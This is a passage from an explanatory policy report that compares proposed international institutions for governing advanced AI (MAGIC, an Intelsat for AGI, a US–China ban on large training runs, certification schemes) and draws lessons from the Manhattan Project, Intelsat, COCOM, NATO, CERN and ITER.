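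Hausenloy and colleagues describe the laboratory's security in more detail than its governance. They name no governing council, voting rule, head, budget or procedure for leaving. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, write that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, and that innovation would go ahead once world leaders and experts had judged it safe. Without a body in which those leaders meet and vote, it is unclear whose judgement would count. Although MAGIC is called a consortium, it would rest on a treaty and its members would give up their own advanced AI projects, whereas members of an ordinary consortium keep control of their own work. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention an alternative that is closer to an ordinary consortium, a network of fewer than ten laboratories that each choose their own research.

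*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects to the whole approach. Its author prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and argues that political agreement creates the conditions for technical work, while joint research will not produce an agreement that governments have failed to reach. The author cites the protection of the ozone layer, for which governments first signed a general convention and then strengthened the controls step by step with the help of experts. The author would still back a joint laboratory if it came with a credible pause.

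### Treaties that license or forbid

States could also leave AI development where it is and make rules for the governments that host it. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the state's regulation met a common standard. Two of Belfield's other institutions combine this idea with a penalty. An International AI Agency would certify national systems, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. He argues that exporters can control AI chips more easily than nuclear goods because each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. A register of chip owners could start with reports from only six companies.

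Scholefield and colleagues would go further and let AI institutes intervene directly. Under their conditional AI safety treaty, a training run above a set size would trigger audits of the developer's models, security and management. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would turn a consortium into a treaty body. The institutes could keep testing models much as they do now, but they would gain the power to pause a company's work, which the British and American institutes lack.

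The condition for a pause is hard to write because, as UK AISI has said, tests cannot prove that a model is safe. If the institutes had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would need evidence such as a trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with its help. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, gives this example. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove safety, so that doubt led to a pause. The burden of proof might determine the outcome in more cases than the institutes' voting rule.

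In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning the largest training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and think nobody, including a regulator or an international laboratory, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement. It could admit other states, but they want few states to have a say in changing the rules so that the council can act fast. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

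Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Among the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil set the lowest limit, at 10²¹, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Forethought would require permission only above 10²⁷, a million times the lowest figure.

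Any fixed limit on computing also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, while Heim and Koessler suggest a review as often as every couple of months. The computing needed would fall by a factor of three between yearly reviews and by a factor of about 1.2 between two-monthly ones. Scher and colleagues would slow this progress by banning research that leads towards superintelligence. They say a ban like this would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

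The table compares the four designs that define their institutions most fully.

| | US-led allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | US–China agreement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing organ | US government | Board of countries with more than 1% of the investment | None named | Executive Council, at first the US and China |
| Votes | None for allies, who may be consulted | By shares, with 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions | No rule | Few states have a say in changing the rules |
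| Management | US agencies run security; private contractors help build the clusters | A contracted company builds the AI; no rule for choosing a head | No head; selected researchers on a secure site | A technical body coordinates limits and inspections |
| Who pays | US, allies and private investors | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Member states, without a formula | Industry and financial markets bear much of the cost of the halt |
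| Enforcement | First call on the best chips | Loss of AI trade | National bans through cloud companies; export controls | Chip monitoring, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |
| Exit or end | Allies and companies may withdraw | No exit clause; new terms by 2045 at the latest | No exit clause | Lasts until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

If a design does not say who would head the organisation, the gap matters most in an emergency, when a board may not have time to meet. Neither Forethought nor Hausenloy and colleagues say which official could then order a halt or who could dismiss that official. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would presumably choose the official.

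### Permission for one very large training run

Suppose a company in California wants to train a model using 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-4. It has the chips and the money, and it expects the model to speed up AI research.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the company needs the project's approval because the run exceeds 10²⁷. It also has to accept oversight to show that it is not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research, so it would have to change its plan. Approval takes only a simple majority, because the list of major decisions covers deployment and the release of weights but not permission to train. The American representative holds a majority of the votes and could approve the run even if all the other founders voted against it. A British company with the same request would need American consent. If the Californian company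 went ahead without permission, the members would need two-thirds of the votes to enforce the rules, so the United States could block that too.

Under MAGIC, the run would be 2,000 times the legal limit. American law would require the company's cloud provider to refuse the job. This rule works less well for a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres and would have to report itself. The run would be legal only inside MAGIC, and only after its researchers had proved smaller models safe. The paper does not say who would examine the proof, how many members would have to accept it, or whether the state hosting the laboratory could object.

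Under the agreement between the United States and China, inspectors can approve medium-sized runs, but a run of this size is illegal. The president could ask the Executive Council to raise the limit, but the council has only two members, so he would presumably have to persuade Beijing. A government in London or Delhi would be bound by the council's decision if it had joined the agreement, but would have no vote unless the council had admitted it. To start the run in secret, the company would have to hide thousands of chips, because the agreement allows no group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored buildings.

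That number suits the upper limit. If each H100 completes about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week, so a small group could train a model that needed approval without asking for it.

Under certification, the company would go to its national regulator. In Belfield's version, the company might submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does, and the regulator might have to approve it in advance. The international agency would not decide on the run itself, but if it thought the regulator careless, it could withdraw the country's certificate, and other states could then stop selling chips to that country. This sanction would probably come too late to stop the current run, though it could prevent the next one. It would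 also have little force against the United States, which controls much of the chip supply.

### Seizure

Partners in a project on American soil have reason to worry that the US government may take it over once it succeeds. To guard against this, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding states access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six founders.

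These devices would make a seizure harder, but they would not rule it out. Running a model usually means decrypting its weights, so the government might take a working copy even if it could not open a stored one. If the founders shut down the data centres, American engineers would still know how they had trained the model and could start again on other chips. If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop a project that cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars, and Washington would be unlikely to sign. If several founders had to agree, a seizure could be over before they did. The draft treaty contains neither the switches nor the divided weights.

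Belfield relies on economic leverage instead. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that the chip supply chain needs, and Britain and Canada have researchers. The partnership would buy a new generation of chips every one to two years, so allies would have repeated chances to withhold them. They might even build a rival project together. Belfield calls this a second-best option and doubts that it is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China.

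Allies' leverage also fades as the project succeeds. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. Forethought's draft treaty promises permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Early Intelsat made a similar promise, and allies did later get a larger share of the votes. But everyone then expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to give up votes if its lead in AI had grown. Allies would therefore do better to insist on strong voting rights at the start than to rely on negotiating them later.

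### A single project and concentrated power

Spreading control of the MAGIC laboratory among many states makes it harder for one of them to seize it. But whoever did gain control, whether a director, a group of scientists or a majority of governments, would have no lawful competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Belfield accepts a similar drawback for his partnership, which might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

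Defenders reply that power is already concentrated. Belfield argues that rising costs alone will leave frontier training to a handful of companies. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, between one and ten people would control superintelligence, with little public oversight. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that a single secure, safe and transparent project would have many benefits and deserves more serious study than it has had.

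The comparison with today's companies is fair but not decisive. Four competing companies can each lose staff and customers to the others, and a regulator can compare their safety records. A monopoly removes these checks, so its constitution has to supply new ones. Belfield calls for oversight by Congress and the courts, and suggests that his International AI Agency could supervise the partnership from outside. This would restore the separation in Ho and colleagues' models between the body that builds AI and the body that inspects it. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency for safety techniques and say that an auditing body like the IAEA could complement MAGIC. They do not say whether either could inspect MAGIC itself or stop its work. This omission is the weakest part of their case, given how much power the laboratory would have.

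Instead of a single project, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave development to one or more companies, within a framework set by government, and encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares. It also calls for stronger corporate governance and a lower risk of states expropriating investors. The paper calls the model "very imperfect" but more practical than a project like CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. Shareholding would spread the profits and perhaps some influence, but it would not stop companies from racing each other unless the governments concerned also agreed on safety.

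### Inspections that rivals will accept

Scher and colleagues avoid the monopoly by banning the dangerous work for everyone. They then have to convince two hostile governments, the United States and China, that neither is doing it in secret. They reject a voluntary register of chips because each country would assume the other was hiding some. Instead, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and each country could also carry out its own checks.

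Such access could expose commercial and military secrets, and the paper lists leaks among the drawbacks of its plan. It argues in response that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and that devices built into the chips could later reduce the need for visits. This is a reasonable answer for large data centres, at least while AI development depends on such chips.

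It is less convincing for the ban on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and their agreement would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find out what these people are doing. But an algorithm can fit on a memory stick, and a government that wants to protect a secret project can choose who attends the interviews. Scher and colleagues admit that a major discovery might come with little warning, and that the agreement would not hold up if a new kind of AI needed far less computing power.

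Scher and colleagues would let states keep their existing chips so that people can go on using today's AI. This also leaves less time for a response, because a state that openly broke the agreement could begin training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they thought it more politically realistic. In Gan's model of a pause between rivals, the agreement fails when the state that was cheated has less than about seven months to respond, so whether states keep their chips could matter more than the number of inspectors.

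The agreement's penalties look strong against small states. The coalition could impose sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt the offending project by other means. Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China need this power over other states, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. But neither power could expect the council to punish the other while they were its only members. If American inspectors found a secret data centre in China, Washington would have to threaten sanctions, sabotage or resuming its own AI development, much as it could without a treaty.

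## Past coalitions and projects led by one state

Allies who joined an American AI project could not be sure how the United States would treat them once it no longer needed their money or chips, but they could look at how it treated earlier partners. It led the wartime atomic bomb project and later the satellite organisation Intelsat, a Western committee on export controls and NATO's military command. In each case the partners had formal rights, and at some point they and the United States wanted different things.

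### The atomic bomb

Britain's atomic research was at first more advanced than America's. In September 1941 its government became the first to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the US Army had begun the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

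Roosevelt and Churchill ended this standoff in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) commits each country never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. In return, Churchill let the US president decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits.

The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Its American members were the Secretary of War and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Britain had two seats and Canada one. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement put the committee under the governments' control. It had no voting rule, end date or procedure for renegotiation.

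Information was shared less freely the closer the work came to production. Committee members and their immediate advisers shared everything, and scientists shared results with colleagues in the same part of the field. But engineers who designed and ran the large plants could exchange only what the committee approved case by case. Britain would most need these engineers' knowledge if it wanted a programme of its own.

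Groves, not the committee, ran the project, and he answered to the Secretary of War and through him to the president. Only 19 members of the British Mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). Some led groups there, and William Penney calculated the height at which the bombs should go off, but this gave the British government no command over the laboratory.

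Britain's strongest right was its veto over the use of the atomic bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how little discussion the veto caused. On 30 April 1945, Britain's military representative in Washington told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's answer. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July, and the Combined Policy Committee noted it three days later. The approval covered any number of attacks on Japan.

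Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. The official historians thought the British knew that their opinion hardly counted. Others argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and saw its wartime use as the best way to keep the Americans cooperating. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single actor. Anderson, Lord Halifax (the ambassador) and Lord Cherwell (Churchill's science adviser) all had reservations, and Halifax asked the US Secretary of War about giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to inform the full Cabinet or the chiefs of staff. Clement Attlee knew nothing about the weapon when he replaced Churchill as prime minister later that month. Only Churchill could have refused consent, and he did not want to, so nobody can say whether Washington would have respected a British refusal.

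Britain's other rights lasted only a little longer than the war. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) shows that Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt died in April 1945 without telling anyone in his government about the agreement. That November President Truman, Attlee and Canada's prime minister signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation".

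Truman and Attlee soon found that they had meant different things by a phrase in their agreement. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records the quarrel. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to American help with its new plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

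Congress then passed a law, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that recognised an international agreement only if the Senate had approved it as a treaty or Congress approved it after the Act. The Quebec Agreement was a secret deal between two leaders, so it met neither condition. The Act also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

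Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange with other countries. According to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), his committee added the strict secrecy provision in April 1946, two months after news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada. Congress's atomic energy committee learnt of Britain's veto only after the Act had passed. British scientists lost access even to reports they had written. Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947, and the last British scientists left Los Alamos that April.

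Britain still had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so stocks built up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947. The settlement of January 1948 gave it most of the ore and ended the British veto by replacing the Quebec Agreement. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed. The Americans could therefore restrict cooperation after they had the ore, and Arneson concedes that they shared less than the British wanted. The exposure in 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, ended what little prospect remained of a joint programme.

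Full cooperation returned only in 1958. By then Britain had tested an atomic bomb (1952) and a hydrogen bomb (November 1957), according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. But President Eisenhower had promised closer collaboration in October 1957, shortly before the successful hydrogen test, so Britain's weapons may not fully explain the change. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had just made Americans feel vulnerable, and Brown gives much of the credit to Sputnik and to the new British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who handled Eisenhower skilfully.

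Congress amended the Act on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defense Agreement the next day. Unlike the wartime deal, this agreement had a basis in American law. It covers nuclear weapons, submarine propulsion and the reduction of nuclear threats, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes exchanges under it that were still going on 65 years later. According to ICAAD, Canada, France, West Germany and three other allies received narrower agreements within a year of the British agreement.

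### Intelsat

Intelsat also began with a dominant partner, but its members had a date for changing the terms. In 1962 Congress passed a law to create Comsat, a private company that would set up a global satellite system with other countries. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists eleven members whose signatures took legal effect in August 1964, among them Britain, Canada, Japan, West Germany and the Vatican. Governments signed an interim agreement, and the bodies that would invest in the system signed a second one. Comsat signed the second for the United States, and post office or telephone authorities signed it for most other countries. Each investor owned a share of the whole system rather than a particular satellite, in proportion to what it paid.

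Comsat cast the American votes, which were a majority, on the committee that governed Intelsat, and it also managed the system for that committee. As manager, it drew up plans and recommended contractors, then voted on those recommendations as the largest shareholder. It also took foreign policy guidance from the US government, so it had to serve that government, its private shareholders and its foreign partners at the same time.

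The partners' main protection was that important decisions needed an extra 12.5% of all votes, which had to come from them. They held about 40% of all votes, so objectors could block Comsat only if they held more than 27 percentage points, or over two-thirds of the partners' votes. The partners could never pass anything that Comsat opposed. European members complained that American companies won most of the contracts, which left their own industries with little experience of building satellites.

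Article IX of the interim agreement gave them a chance to change this. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and governments to hold a conference soon afterwards. The deadline led the United States to prepare, and an American paper of October 1967, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, begins by citing the article. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference, 1969) shows that one of its committees reviewed membership, the main organs and voting.

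However, the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States. The permanent agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, three years later than the drafters of the interim agreement had hoped.

The new terms weighted votes on the board of governors by each member's use of the satellites and capped any governor's share at 40%. A decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. The United States could therefore no longer pass a decision alone, and it could block one only if at least three other governors joined it. Governments also got an assembly in which each had one vote. A director-general took over as chief executive, though Comsat continued to provide technical management under a contract that ended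 in 1979.

The United States had several reasons to accept this. Every international satellite call needed a ground station in the other country, and foreign telephone authorities controlled those stations. Europeans were also starting to build satellites, and a rival system would have undermined the American plan for a single global one. Forethought's proposal to copy Intelsat for AI includes the same promise to renegotiate, but the first of these reasons would not apply, because a data centre in Texas can run without a foreign partner.

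### COCOM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) dealt with technology that its members did not want the Soviet bloc to have, which is a closer parallel to AI chips. The United States and its West European allies set it up in 1949, and it eventually grew to 17 members, including Japan. It met in Paris and had no treaty and only a small staff. Members agreed lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government then applied the lists through its own export licences.

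A Dutch company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Moscow applied to its own ministry, which could ask COCOM for an exception. COCOM decided by consensus, so any other member could block the exception. If the Dutch government had ignored a refusal, COCOM would have had no court to turn to and no power to fine it. COCOM also had no inspectors, so it relied on members to find out what their own companies were doing.

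American pressure made up for some of this. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents used waivers to keep the aid going. The United States also required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting American parts or technology. This leverage lasted longer, because European and Japanese manufacturers depended on American components long after American aid had ended.

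Partners still defied Washington when their trade mattered enough to them. In 1957 Britain dropped the tighter controls that members applied to China, and most of the others followed, while the United States kept its embargo. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments, among others, told the companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalised some of the companies but lifted the sanctions within five months.

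In COCOM's worst failure, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Toshiba, sold a Soviet shipyard large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales took place between 1982 and 1984, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model that it could lawfully export. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to COCOM in late 1985, but Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They acted only after American officials pressed them with further evidence and newspapers reported the story in 1987.

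Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the parent company's two top executives resigned. Japan and Norway tightened their export controls. The US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. The American ban was a heavier penalty than any COCOM could have imposed, but it came years after the shipyard had received the machines. Experts also disputed how much damage the sale had done, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before it.

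COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet threat had ended. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later, with a wider membership and no veto over another member's exports. The United States still had leverage, but most of its partners no longer saw a danger that justified letting others block their sales.

### NATO's military command

NATO is a treaty body with a lead state. Its members signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 and created an integrated command after the Korean War began. Dwight Eisenhower became the first Supreme Allied Commander Europe in 1951, and American officers have held the post since. The US president nominates the commander, and the allies approve the choice.

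NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe receives political direction from the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a representative and decisions need consensus. A committee of the members' defence chiefs gives the council military advice. The same officer also commands American forces in Europe, and in that role he answers to the US defence secretary and the president through a shorter reporting line.

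Allied governments assign units to the commander for particular tasks, and they can attach conditions or take the units back. Each country mostly pays for its own forces, and a comparatively small common budget covers headquarters and shared facilities. The United States keeps the most important power, because only its president can release American nuclear weapons.

A dispute in Kosovo in June 1999 showed that NATO's supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, did not have the final say over British soldiers, even though he outranked their general. Russian troops had reached Pristina airport before NATO's force, and Clark wanted to block the runways so that the Russians could not fly in reinforcements. General Mike Jackson, the British officer in charge on the ground, refused because he feared a battle with Russia. He appealed to the British government, which supported him, and the US government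 did not insist.

France went further in 1966, when President de Gaulle, objecting to American dominance, withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and gave allied troops about a year to leave the country. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France stayed in the alliance, kept its seat on the council and rejoined most of the command structure only in 2009. The treaty had no provision for this partial membership, but it was possible because French officers had never lost command of French troops.

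Under the treaty, any member could request a review after ten years, and after twenty years any member could leave on one year's notice. De Gaulle acted three years before members could leave, which may be one reason he withdrew France from the command rather than the treaty.

### What the partners held

| Arrangement | What the leader needed from partners | Terms for change in the founding text | Result when interests parted |
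|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic project | Scientists during the war, then uranium | None | Britain lost most cooperation for twelve years |
| Intelsat | Ground stations and foreign customers | Report by 1969, followed by a conference | The US lost its majority, and Comsat lost control |
| COCOM | Partners' control over their own exports | No founding treaty | Partners sometimes defied the US and kept their seats |
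| NATO | Bases, territory and troops | Review after ten years, exit after twenty | France left the command but not the alliance |

Partners did best when the leader needed them continuously. A ground station or an air base, for example, works only as long as its owner allows it to. Britain's wartime leverage faded because the Americans kept the solutions British scientists had given them and the uranium they already held. Britain's AI Security Institute may have the same temporary kind of leverage. Its testing skills are valuable to Washington now, but Congress could pay for an American team that would make them less so.

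A fixed date for renegotiation gives a coalition's members only limited leverage over the lead state. COCOM's members had leverage without one because they controlled their own factories and customs officers. Intelsat's members had a date but still waited until 1973 for new terms, and they probably would not have won such good ones without their ground stations. The date did oblige the United States to attend a conference at a time it had not chosen. Britain had no right to require renegotiation after the war, so the uranium talks began only when the United States ran short of uranium.

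Secrecy let Roosevelt and Churchill reach agreement quickly, but it left the agreement without defenders in Congress. If a president promised allies access to AI models in a private letter, that promise would likewise have few if any defenders in Congress once he left office.

### How far the comparison goes

The United States led all four of these arrangements within the same half-century, and for most of that time the members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. The cases therefore cannot show how a coalition led by China would behave, or one led by the United States without a common enemy. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of leverage and written terms, since Intelsat and NATO had both.

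If writers mostly choose past arrangements that lasted or achieved something spectacular, readers will overestimate a lead state's ability to hold partners together. Designers of AI institutions pick the Manhattan Project and Intelsat because both are famous and left large archives. Few propose copying the South-East Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance that dissolved in 1977 after years of disagreement among its members.

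Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them question the comparison themselves. Some point out that history happened only once, so we cannot see what would have happened otherwise. Others note that AI is mostly software, that it changes faster than nuclear technology, that private companies build it, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful despite such differences, for instance by supplying concepts or by showing why a method that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

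That defence works better for some lessons than for others. Hatz's point about differences applies directly to the 1946 Act, which transferred all government-owned fissile material, plants and atomic secrets to a single commission. Congress could shut Britain out with one law because the American state already owned nearly everything that mattered. The AI models that Britain lost access to in 2026 belonged to companies with foreign customers. Unlike the Manhattan Project, those companies have a commercial reason to want access restored, though they still have to obey an American order.

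## Past research consortia and treaty agencies

The partners in the American-led projects had to bargain with one dominant state. Other international organisations have tried to share control more evenly through written rules on votes, money and staff. Members of CERN and the fusion project ITER pool work, as do the national measurement institutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect what states do on their own territory. CERN and ITER rest on treaties but do not police states, so they are more useful models for a consortium than for an inspectorate.

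### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took eight years to get from a proposal to a working machine. The documents in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* begin with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. A UNESCO resolution followed in 1950. In February 1952 European governments set up a temporary council to choose a site and design machines before they committed to paying for them. They signed the CERN convention in July 1953, and the first accelerator started up in 1957.

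CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in a Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds. Appointing or dismissing the director-general requires two-thirds of all members. The director-general runs the laboratory and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government. Members pay in proportion to their national income over the previous three years, and a state that falls about two years behind loses its vote. A member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following financial year.

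Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and has the same vote as the smallest member. CERN's convention makes this easier to accept, because states can stay out of some programmes and only participants vote on the details. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results, so a state that loses a vote gives up little and still gets the science. The convention does not require any member to share information against its security interests. An AI laboratory would have many more secrets that its members could disagree about sharing.

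CERN's scientists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's founding treaty helped by providing a steady cash income, which managers could redirect when something went wrong. When they found in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider and its experiments would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned, they cut other research, took a loan from the European Investment Bank and spread the payments over more years. But the science also suited cooperation, since no European country could afford such a machine alone and no company wanted to sell what it produced.

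The collider's large detectors are closer to a pure consortium. Well over a hundred universities and institutes built parts for each of the two biggest, ATLAS and CMS, under memoranda of understanding that were not legally binding, and the detectors worked. Institutions can therefore pool equipment without a binding contract when the people who build it also want to use it.

### ITER

ITER, under construction in southern France, is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the fuel. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They also contribute mostly parts rather than money, but the results have been much worse.

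Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), the project's Council must agree unanimously to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the main management structure or alter the cost shares. On most other matters, members seek consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. The EU pays 45.5% of construction costs and the other members just over 9% each.

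Each member has a domestic agency that is legally independent of the central ITER Organization. To get a component made, the central staff write the specifications and sign an arrangement with the agency, which then chooses a domestic manufacturer. If the part is late or does not fit, the director-general has no contract with the manufacturer to enforce. Members wanted this system so that their industries would gain experience in fusion. As a result, six countries made the superconducting cable, and Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel between them, and each used its own manufacturing techniques and tolerances.

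The agreement also requires the Council to appoint an independent management assessor every two years. The 2013 assessors, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to a leaked summary quoted in Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The journal Science (2014) reported their findings that the Council acted only when its members agreed unanimously, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule, and that management was top-heavy, partly because senior posts had to reflect each member's share of the funding. When domestic agencies disagreed with the central managers, some went behind their backs to the Council's delegates. The Council restricted the report to a small group of readers.

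Bigot's *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, written soon after he became director-general in March 2015, blames the treaty for leaving nobody with clear authority over the whole project. The deputy directors-general ran departments while also representing their home countries. He was right that the treaty had divided the work among independent agencies. However, it did not require unanimity on annual budgets, senior appointments or technical documents. The Council could have voted on those and chose not to. Bigot also changed a good deal without a treaty amendment, which all seven members would have had to ratify. He took the job on condition that he got full authority, brought the heads of the domestic agencies onto a board that met at least monthly, and asked for a reserve fund he could spend quickly.

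The treaty created the assessor, but members listened only under outside pressure. A 2011 review had raised many of the same problems as the 2013 one. After the 2013 review, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened to remove that funding from the budget.

| Forecast | First operation | Full fusion fuel | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | | €5 billion |
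| 2010–2012 | 2019, then 2020 | | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more than before |

The forecasts come from CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, for 2006, and from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* for later years. The nine-year slip in 2024 overstates the delay, because the 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. The ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) puts the delay in reaching full magnetic energy at about three years and the delay in reaching full fusion fuel at about four. It attributes the delays to the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, poor quality and optimistic planning. Any organisation building this machine would have faced the first two. French safety law applies on the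 site, and the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in 2022.

Progress has since improved. By late July 2026 the project had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). ITER expects to install the last section by mid-2027. Europe's final vacuum vessel sector arrived on 2 October after 16 years of work, as OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reported. The project is still about two decades behind what was promised in 2006.

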